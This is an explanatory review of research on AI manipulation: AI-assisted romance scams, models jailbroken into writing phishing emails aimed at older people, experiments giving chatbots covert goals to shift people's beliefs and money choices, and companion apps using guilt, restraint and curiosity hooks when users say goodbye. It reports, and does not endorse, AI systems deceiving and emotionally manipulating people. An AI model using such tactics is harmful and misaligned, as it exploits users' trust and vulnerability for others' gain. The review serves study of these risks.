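They then ran a week-long experiment in which participants chatted with a human operator and an AI agent, without knowing that one of them was a machine. Participants trusted the AI more (p = 0.007). They also complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human operators'.

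This is the best direct comparison available, but the study was small, and complying with a researcher's request is much easier than handing over one's savings. The human operators may also have been less practised or less motivated than professional scammers. Even so, an AI agent could make these scams more common without outperforming a professional, because it costs much less.

A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows why the cost matters. A scammer profits from pursuing a type of target when:

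**chance of success × average amount taken > cost of the conversation**

If a successful scam brings in $10,000 and weeks of human labour cost $200 per target, the scammer needs to succeed with more than one target in 50 to profit. If a model reduces the cost to $5, the threshold falls to one in 2,000. It then becomes worthwhile to contact people who were previously too wary or had too little money to justify the effort.

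Gressel and colleagues also ran romance-baiting conversations through popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. For most of such a conversation, two people ask about each other's day, and only the purpose behind the messages is harmful.

### Phishing aimed at older people

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link or give away information. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen tested the safeguards of six leading models and found that several could be made to write phishing emails for older people. With Reuters, they sent some of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link.

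Reuters reported that five of the nine emails drew clicks. Two of these came from Meta AI, two from Grok and one from Claude. Nine emails are too few to rank the models. The study shows that AI-written phishing works on some older people, but it didn't test emails written by people, so it can't show whether the AI-written ones work better.

An earlier experiment by Heiding and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison, though not with older people. Among 101 participants, 54% clicked on links in personalised emails that an AI system produced automatically, the same share as for emails written by human experts. For generic phishing emails, the share was 12%. The two studies used different emails and recruited people differently, so the 11% among older people does not mean that they are less gullible than the earlier participants.

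Phishing also depends less on reading emotion than romance scams do, because a single email can appeal to fear or loneliness but cannot adjust to the recipient's reaction. The results are therefore better evidence of how readily models will help a fraudster than of how dangerous emotional skill is in a long conversation.

### Who can see the aim and who can stop it

Advertising and fraud differ in who knows what the assistant is being used for, and in who has the power to intervene.

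| | Advertising in an assistant | AI-assisted fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim | The advertiser, through its product and targeting, and the AI company, through its ad system | The fraudster |
| Who can see it | The AI company; users see a label and a partial explanation | The fraudster; the AI company may see the requests but often not their purpose |
| Who could stop it | The AI company, regulators and, in part, the user | The AI company, messaging services, banks and the police |

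An AI company has little reason to protect fraudsters, who bring it some subscription income but a lot of bad publicity. It can ban an account once it knows the account is used for fraud, but recognising the fraud is difficult, and it can't ban a criminal who runs an open-weight model on private computers. In that case a bank may be better able to help, because a large transfer to a new cryptocurrency account looks suspicious even if the messages that led to it don't.

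With advertising, the company can see what its system is doing but also earns money from the ads. OpenAI could check whether distressed users see different ads or click more often, and could change the ad auction if they did. Outsiders can't check this without access to its records. Users can turn off personalisation, or turn off ads entirely in exchange for fewer free messages, but they have to suspect a problem before they would look for these settings.

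## Experiments on whether AI can manipulate people

An advertiser or fraudster gains little from redirecting an assistant unless the assistant can change what people believe or do. Researchers have tested whether models can do this by giving them a covert goal, having volunteers talk to them, and comparing the volunteers' choices before and after. The models changed many people's stated opinions and preferences. The evidence that they changed what people did with money is weaker, and very few experiments have tested whether responding to emotion makes a model more persuasive.

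### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries: the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Google DeepMind (2026) bases its tests of new models for harmful manipulation on this work.

Each study had four steps:

1. Participants gave their view or preference on a scale from 0 to 100.
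2. About a third of them chatted with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another third chatted with a model that had only the covert goal, along with instructions not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The rest read information cards that favoured one side.
3. Participants gave their view again.
4. They then had two chances to act on it, one of which involved giving up or risking part of their bonus payment.

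In the policy studies, participants could donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group that shared their view. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then chose whether to stake a real bonus of about $1 on their decision. In the health studies, they compared two supplements and could exchange some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

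The table combines the results from all three countries. "Changed sides" covers people who initially opposed the position the model or cards favoured. "Became firmer" covers people who were neutral or already leaned towards that position, and moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Covert goal and manipulative tactics | Covert goal only | Information cards |
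|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: became firmer | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: became firmer | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: became firmer | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

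Akbulut and colleagues report these differences as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 327 people changed sides after talking to the model with manipulative tactics and 175 did not, for odds of 1.87. For the cards, the odds were 153 to 282, or 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The odds ratio for becoming firmer in a financial preference was 4.76.

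The same model had smaller effects on what participants did with their money. In finance, it multiplied the odds that they would stake their bonus by 1.52, but the odds ratios for donating (1.25) and paying for a supplement (1.16) were too small to distinguish from chance. Participants in the policy studies were more willing to sign a petition, which cost them nothing (odds ratio 1.34).

The finance result is good evidence that the model influenced people, but not that it harmed them. The researchers chose at random which fund the model would promote, so some participants may have ended up with a more suitable fund than they started with. Staking the bonus was not clearly a bad decision either, since the rules said it could double, stay the same or halve.

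*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which 572 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how people divided the money. However, the researchers told everyone that the study involved no deception, so it tested open advice rather than advice with a hidden goal.

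The DeepMind results are harder to interpret because the comparison group read information cards instead of talking to an AI. Some of the effect in finance may come from the conversation itself, which let people ask about technical details. In health, the cards were written as reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. The weak results in health therefore don't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health.

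Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to commit money in the policy and health studies, but fewer of them became firmer in their views.

### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. These were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning another group, casting doubt on other sources of information, and making people doubt their own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model with only a covert goal and no instructions to manipulate.

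The first model used these tactics more than three times as often as the second, but it was not significantly better at changing people's views on policy. How often a model used the tactics was therefore a poor guide to how well they worked. One likely reason is that both models argued for the same kind of goal and could make many of the same ordinary arguments. If those arguments caused most of the change in people's views, adding guilt or fear would make little difference.

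Some tactics may be counterproductive. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned another group or cast doubt on other sources. The team revised these results after finding an error in how it had filtered the data, so accounts based on the first version may differ.

These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A model may use fear or guilt only after someone has resisted its first arguments, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are. To test this, researchers would have to choose at random which conversations contained an appeal to guilt. The correlations were also not adjusted for the number of combinations examined, so a few could be due to chance.

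Errors in detecting the tactics could also hide a real relationship. The language model that identified them was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to include difficult cases.

Explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics did make the model more influential in some of the other studies. In the health study, 55% of people changed sides after talking to the model given these instructions, compared with 41% for the model given only a goal. People's financial preferences also became firmer more often. The researchers did not count the tactics used in those conversations, so they can't say which ones were responsible. The results also come from short conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas users of a companion app that makes them feel guilty about saying goodbye may already be attached to it.

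### A hidden incentive without a list of strategies

A smaller experiment used a neutral chatbot for comparison, which helps separate the effect of a hidden aim from the effect of having a conversation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 233 people to make either financial or emotional decisions. Each person considered three imaginary situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with a conflict with a close friend.

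Every situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but high subscription fees. In the emotional situations, the good option was addressing the problem constructively, and the harmful ones were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

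The neutral version tried to help the user. The second version had a hidden incentive to promote one of the harmful options. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points for success, 50 for steering the user to another harmful option and none if the user chose the good one. The third version had the same incentive and a list of manipulation strategies from psychological research.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden incentive | Hidden incentive and strategies |
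|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Sabour and colleagues give slightly different financial figures in their abstract (35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the hidden incentive), but the difference is still large. The people counted as moving to a harmful option include some who had started with a different harmful option.

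Giving GPT-4o a list of strategies added almost nothing to the effect of the hidden objective, which suggests that someone with no knowledge of psychology could set up an effective manipulator. But the second version's instructions also told it to reason about the user's emotions and about weaknesses linked to their personality, and all three versions had the results of a short personality test. Sabour and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in concluding that a hidden objective is sufficient, because the experiment doesn't show that it would have worked as well without this guidance.

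When the model had the list, 45.8% of its replies in emotional situations aimed to make the user feel good, while only 5.1% used guilt. This fits the earlier evidence that training for approval can teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. Pleasing people also makes manipulation harder to notice. In the emotional situations, 86.4% of people who talked to the version with only a hidden incentive called it helpful, almost the same as for the neutral version (87.1%).

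Participants were more suspicious of financial advice than of advice about emotional situations. Among those who received financial advice, 28.9% of those using the version with strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the version with only an incentive. In emotional situations, the shares were under 10% for both versions. The strategies may therefore have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

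People with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to move to a harmful financial option. The association was weak and was one of many the researchers tested, so it needs confirmation. The decisions were also hypothetical. Someone choosing how another person should respond to criticism at work has less reason to resist bad advice than someone whose own job is at stake.

### Predicting how far a belief will move

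*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could estimate how much a conversation changes someone, using conversations collected between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and UK. A safety team needs such an estimate if counting manipulative tactics doesn't reveal how much the person changed.

Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to the model for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again. For the question about loneliness, the statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. The model sometimes had a harmful incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it, and sometimes a beneficial one. Two groups talked to versions with no hidden incentive. In half of the conditions, the model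 also received a profile of the participant.

Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting movement in either direction. Some of this is noise, because few people put a slider in exactly the same place twice. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a person's belief would shift in the harmful direction. A repeat with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash found an average movement of 15.8 points.

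Shen and colleagues then applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation, deception or unethical persuasion. Nearly all of the scores were almost uncorrelated with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception was a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, which had a correlation of only 0.14. These methods may be useful for finding manipulative language, but they can't show which conversations had the greatest effect.

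The researchers also gave four language models each conversation and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, with GPT-4o doing best. Adding personal details made little difference for three of the four models.

This is much better than the detection methods, but GPT-4o's predictions were still wrong by 14.3 points on average. Always predicting no change would have been wrong by 15.7 points, the average amount that people's ratings moved, and two of the other models did slightly worse than that. The predictions contain information about who will change more, but they are too inaccurate for judging what happened to a particular user.

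### The dispute over personal information

Researchers disagree about whether having information about a person makes a model more persuasive. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages a model tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 debated people on controversial issues, using basic information about them such as age, gender and political affiliation.

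*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly describes the importance of personalisation as a matter of consensus, and cites Salvi's study as showing that it raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. That figure compares GPT-4 given personal information with human opponents who had none, so it combines the effect of the information with any advantage GPT-4 had over people.

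The strongest evidence on the other side is about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. They tried three kinds of personalisation. In the first, they told the model what the participant thought about the issue and why. In the other two, they used this information and nine further details, such as age and party, either to train the model or to select its most persuasive replies.

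On average, personalisation moved people's views by only an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. No method in any of the three studies added more than one point.

A model told to use plenty of facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that campaigners use, reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experiences, did worse than simply asking for persuasion. Across strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

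The models' claims were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and its persuasiveness depended on the number of claims rather than how many were false. A person in a chat can rarely check 25 claims as they arrive, so a large amount of information can overwhelm their judgement even without an appeal to emotion.

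Several differences in design could explain why the studies disagree:

- **What the model already knows.** In a conversation, even a model without a profile can read everything the person writes and adapt to it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured what a profile adds to that, which may be little. A model that writes a single advertisement has no such opportunity, so a profile could matter more.
- **What the profile contains.** A personality profile might suggest how to phrase an advertisement, while age and party affiliation may say little about why someone holds a particular view.
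- **What counts as success.** A person can find a message more convincing without changing their mind. The size of an effect can also look very different depending on the measure. For example, an 81.2% increase in the odds would raise a 30% chance of success to about 44%, which sounds less dramatic.
- **The subject.** People may have firmer opinions about immigration than about which phone to buy.

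The first explanation can't account for everything, because in 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found little benefit from tailoring short political messages that involved no conversation.

Personalisation can also make a message less effective. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic donation requests with requests personalised for the recipient and requests personalised for the wrong kind of person. Correctly personalised requests raised more money than generic ones in only one of its two studies, while wrongly personalised requests did worse than generic ones in both. Emotional tailoring may carry the same risk because models often misidentify what people feel. For example, expressing sympathy to someone who is annoyed may be less effective than expressing none.

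The political trials are convincing evidence that adding a profile does little to change political opinions. They are much weaker evidence about emotional exploitation, since knowing someone's age and party is very different from knowing that they are currently lonely. Facts also suit arguments about taxation, but may matter less to someone deciding whether to keep talking to a chatbot. Researchers would need to test whether a model given information about a person's current emotional state can persuade them better than the same model without it.

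### Adapting to a person's body in real time

In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions on subjects such as education and social media.

In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. The researchers instructed it to infer the person's state, adjust its tone, and not mention the measurements. In the other two, it received neither the data nor these instructions. The researchers revealed the sensing only after the first two conversations.

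Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across all four conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without. The average difference in attitude was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale.

These are large effects for such a subtle change, but the experiment can't show that the data about people's bodies caused them. The instructions changed along with the data, and telling a model to think about someone's state and choose a suitable tone might help even if the data were meaningless. The adaptive chatbot also asked questions in fewer of its replies (68% compared with 92%), so it may just have sounded more confident. Giving the model the same instructions with another person's heart rate would separate these explanations.

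Wei and colleagues had tested the data and instructions separately before the main trial, but only to see whether the replies visibly changed. Judges saw signs that the model was adapting to emotion in almost every comparison when it had both, in 15% with only the instructions, and in 3% with only the data. This shows that the model used the data, but not that it identified anyone's emotion correctly, since a racing heart can mean anger, excitement or discomfort with the headset.

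After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the adaptive chatbot's advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank to 0.33 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Its effect on attitudes did not clearly shrink. Disclosure might make people think less of a persuader without protecting them from it. But every participant learned about the sensing at the same point in the experiment, so fatigue or practice could also have contributed. One participant who knew about the sensing said they "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

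Robots can adapt in a similar way. In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025), a small robot talked to people about studying, caffeine and sleep, and chose among eight versions of each question according to the last emotion it had recognised. The researchers then offered participants a drink as they left, to see whether the conversation had affected their choice. This tests behaviour without asking people about their opinions, although choosing a drink is a minor decision.

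### Paid volunteers and brief conversations

Most participants in these trials were paid volunteers, and many had to keep talking for a set number of turns. A real user can close the app when the advice becomes tiresome, so the trials may overestimate how much a model can influence people. Hackenburg and colleagues partly addressed this by letting people leave after two exchanges without losing their fee. The conversations still lasted seven turns and about nine minutes on average. But these participants had signed up for a study, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot in ordinary life.

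Researchers may instead underestimate the effect because their trials are brief. A chatbot in a trial has a few minutes to influence a stranger, while an assistant with a memory can spend months learning what someone worries about and gaining their trust. Most of the trials also measured opinions only immediately afterwards, but Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month. They found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained, so at least some political persuasion lasts.

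Ethics rules limit how much harm researchers can risk. Akbulut and colleagues put only a few dollars at stake, Shen and colleagues avoided subjects such as self-harm, and Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions. These limits are necessary, but they leave unclear how people would respond to manipulation that threatened their savings or friendships. People may resist harder when more is at stake, or they may be too distressed to resist.

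Few participants were in distress. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness, and Akbulut and colleagues say that research on personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people is still needed. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), an experiment whose tactics included emotional urgency, recruited its 120 participants from academic mailing lists and professional online communities, and all of them had used chatbots before. Such participants are a poor substitute for vulnerable people, such as someone recently widowed who talks to a chatbot every night.

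Even a very large trial can miss serious harm to a small group, because its main results are averages. Suppose that 2% of users are highly vulnerable, which was enough for a model to learn to target them in the training experiments described earlier. In a group of 500 people, that is ten. If manipulation made all ten change sides when none would have otherwise, the share of the group changing sides would rise by only two percentage points. With 500 people in each group, chance alone can produce a difference of about six points. To detect the effect, researchers would have to identify vulnerable participants in advance and recruit enough of them to analyse separately, but the exclusion rules are meant to keep these people out of the trials.

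## Companion apps that use emotion to keep people from leaving

A companion app is built around a lasting friendship, romance or supportive relationship with an AI character. Many earn more the longer people use them, through advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. Users often say goodbye before closing the app, as they would to a friend. A goodbye is an unusually easy social cue to detect, and the app can still reply before the user leaves.

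De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when users try to leave. They searched three collections of chats for 60 farewell expressions, such as "goodbye" and "ttyl" (talk to you later). At least one appeared in 23.2% of conversations with the early chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5% of those with the wellbeing app Flourish, and 11.8% of those from an earlier study of loneliness.

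Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and their share passed 50% among the most engaged users. The method may explain some of that rise, because a word like "bye" has more chances to appear in a long conversation. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas describes the goodbye as a voluntary signal that a company is tempted to use when its revenue depends on engagement.

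### Six ways to answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, holding 200 conversations with each app. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two people sorted the replies and agreed almost every time. Six manipulative tactics appeared among the replies.

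| Tactic | What the reply does | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the character | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Questions the user about leaving | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user would miss | An offer to show a selfie | 16% |
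| Restraint | Implies that the user needs permission to go | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | A new remark on the old subject | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

At least one tactic appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. None appeared in Flourish's. The average for the other five apps was 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies), or 31% with Flourish included. An earlier version of the paper's abstract gave 43%, since corrected to 37%.

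The abstract also refers to "real farewells", but simulated users sent them, and only the apps' replies were real. These users had new accounts, so the test can show how an app treats a new user, but not how it treats someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year. The 37.4% is also an average across apps that isn't weighted by how many people use each one.

Some of the tactics are also common in polite conversation. A friend might well say "leaving already?" at the end of an evening, and the audit did not compare the apps' messages with human conversations. In a later experiment, though, people rated an example of each of five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

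### What the replies did to people

De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then had to send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie answered with either a kind farewell or one of the manipulative replies. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

The table's last column comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale from 0 to 100.

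| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. The most effective was a hook in which Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing before the user left. A language model normally writes its replies one at a time, so the extra message probably didn't exist until the user asked for it.

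The paper reports that manipulative farewells raised engagement by up to 14 times. The baseline was very small, since most people who got a neutral farewell sent nothing more. The manipulative farewells added 82 seconds per goodbye. That is little time for one person, but if the effect held in a real app with a million goodbyes a day, the company would gain almost 23,000 hours of use daily.

Comparing the hook with a kind farewell probably overstates the effect of the hook, because the farewell closes the conversation, while a promise to say one more thing can be kept only if the user writes back. A harmless question, such as whether the user had plans for the evening, would have been a better control. It would have shown how much of the effect came from the manipulation and how much from leaving the conversation open.

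### Curiosity, anger and politeness

The researchers asked participants how they felt when they read Jessie's reply, then tested which feelings statistically explained the extra engagement. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of it. Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because an annoyed person may write back to object and then leave.

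Guilt may matter more outside the laboratory. De Freitas and colleagues expected it to have a weak effect because people feel guilty mainly towards those they are close to, and 15 minutes is too short to become close to Jessie. The result is therefore little evidence of how guilt affects someone who believes that a character has depended on them for months.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely. One told Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Much of what the app would record as engagement was people trying to leave politely.

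Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared 5-minute and 15-minute chats. The hook worked equally well after either length, and it made people more curious without making the conversation more enjoyable. De Freitas concludes in the Gazette that nobody should feel immune. The experiment shows that the hook can work without a long relationship, but it did not test the needier appeals.

As in most of the persuasion trials, the participants were paid, and here they said goodbye because they were instructed to. This makes the exact number of seconds a poor forecast for a real app, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between replies, which were randomly assigned.

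*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), Harvard VPAL's summary of a talk by De Freitas, reports a newer finding that curiosity does less to keep people in a conversation when they perceive manipulative intent.

### The cheapest tactic for the company

A company that uses these tactics risks annoying its customers, but the risk depends heavily on the tactic. People who read the needy or restraining replies were much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others. They were also more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. The hook did no worse than a neutral reply on any of these measures, even though people rated it more manipulative.

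The tactic that held people longest therefore also did the company the least harm. A company that compared versions of its app and tracked both usage and cancellations would probably drop the pleading and keep the hook. In the Gazette, De Freitas advised app makers to reconsider using such tactics or consider using only some of them, which leaves room for this choice. However, the study did not track real cancellations, and what people say about an invented app may differ from what they do with a character they like.

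### Whether anyone designed it

The audit does not show that any company set out to manipulate people who say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, developers' instructions or something less deliberate. A model may have learned reluctant farewells from human writing, and a company that rewarded longer sessions would make them more common, just as Meta's reward for hearts led a model to say goodbye too often.

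The appeals to stay may also come from how the characters are written. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai. Users, rather than the company, write many of the characters on such platforms. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will object when the user leaves, and a line in which he grabs the user's arm resembles a stage direction from a romance. The company still chooses which characters to promote and what they may say.

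Features that somebody had to build are better evidence of design than text that a language model writes. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025 and recorded 276 instances of dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards what benefits the company at the user's expense. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual money for opening the app each day. Replika placed the user's companion in the background of the page that sells subscriptions. The researchers found it unclear how to cancel a subscription in four of the five apps.

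The researchers also told the characters they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most replied with sadness or asked for a reason. Nomi wrote "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. These were single messages, so they show that such replies occur in normal use but not how often.

### What Flourish shows

Flourish gave no manipulative reply in 200 attempts, so its true rate under the same test is probably below 2%. A chatbot can evidently be supportive and still let people leave. The experiment also supports this, since the neutral version of Jessie differed only in its closing line.

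It is harder to say why Flourish behaved differently. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its owners, and it sold no paid extras at the time. It also offers a single companion for wellbeing instead of millions of characters for role-play. Replika has a single companion too but used the tactics in 31% of its replies, so that feature can't be the whole explanation. Apps with ads didn't consistently have higher rates either. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps.

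Flourish shows that it is technically possible for an app to avoid using emotion to keep people from leaving. But because Flourish has nothing extra to sell, it doesn't show whether a company that depends on engagement would choose to do the same.

Designers have begun to consider how a relationship with a companion chatbot could end well. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that people coped better when they had chosen to end the relationship and the ending was clearly final. When they blamed the platform for a change and thought it could be undone, they tended to get stuck trying to repair the companion. According to the study, current platforms treat these relationships as indefinite by default.

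### Break-ups with real users

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people, nearly all aged 18 to 25, who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again for the study several years later, the character told her that it had missed her.

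The most extreme case involved a woman who tried to leave a possessive character on Character.ai. The character begged her to stay and threatened to kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her, and she told the researchers she was scared to try such a relationship again. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a novel, which may explain the threat but does not excuse a product that sends one to someone trying to leave.

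Another participant said that when she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay to continue. If her account is right, the app charged her to repair a quarrel that its own character had prolonged, which is emotional exploitation whether or not anyone planned it.

Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's instinct to look after a relationship. Their evidence comes from a few volunteers, who chose which messages to share. Some had already posted about their experiences online. This evidence can show that these things happen in long relationships, but not how common they are.

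### General assistants

De Freitas and colleagues left general assistants such as ChatGPT out of their audit. Several benchmarks test these assistants for related behaviour, but not only when users say goodbye.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to draw out six kinds of dark pattern, including user retention. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 with 368 prompts based on psychological theory and user data. All four models encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries. That isn't always a fault, since a warm answer to a lonely person may be the right one.

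*CompanionBench* (2026) tries to distinguish real support from performed warmth. In its tests, models built for role-play created the most immersive experience but ranked near the bottom overall. An app's ability to make a character feel real is evidently a poor sign of how well it supports the user.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent results. It tested 26 models, including several released in September 2026. The prompts were real messages to ChatGPT, some of them rewritten to make problems easier to see. Another model then checked each reply against nine rules. One rule forbids "engagement hooks", which include encouragement to return, warmth beyond what the user asked for, and cliffhangers such as the promise of one more thing.

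xAI's Grok-4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8% of checks. Grok-3, from 19 months earlier, had the highest, at 67.3%. The rate was 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, while the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen were at around 60%. Developers can therefore reduce this behaviour quickly, and a more capable model does not necessarily show less of it. Giving one Claude model more time to reason made no difference.

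Huang and colleagues chose each check because an older model had already failed it, so these percentages come from difficult cases and don't show how often everyday chats go wrong. The overall rate also combines hooks with other problems, such as flattery and failing to disclose being an AI, so a low score doesn't prove that a model rarely uses hooks. Across all the models, one of the two most common failures, at a rate of 63%, was offering the AI as a source of comfort or a replacement for human company when a user was distressed or having trouble with a relationship.

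Grok-4.7 broke at least one rule in 39% of 229 real conversations of two to five turns, compared with 32% of single messages. Part of the increase is because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. The researchers have kept these conversations private, so developers can't train their models to pass this part of the test. The models with the best scores on the public messages also did best on the private conversations.

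### What users notice

Benchmarks judge a model's words but don't measure whether people would see anything wrong with them. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily noticed violations of strong social norms, such as sexualised role-play or false claims of authority. They often missed flattery and politeness, or took them for normal chatbot behaviour, particularly when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement.

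This fits the results on farewells, where users complained when the app described grabbing their arm but were mostly curious when it promised one more thing. Real users probably notice manipulation less than Shi and colleagues' participants did, because the participants could compare the manipulative reply with a neutral one, while users see only the reply the app gives.

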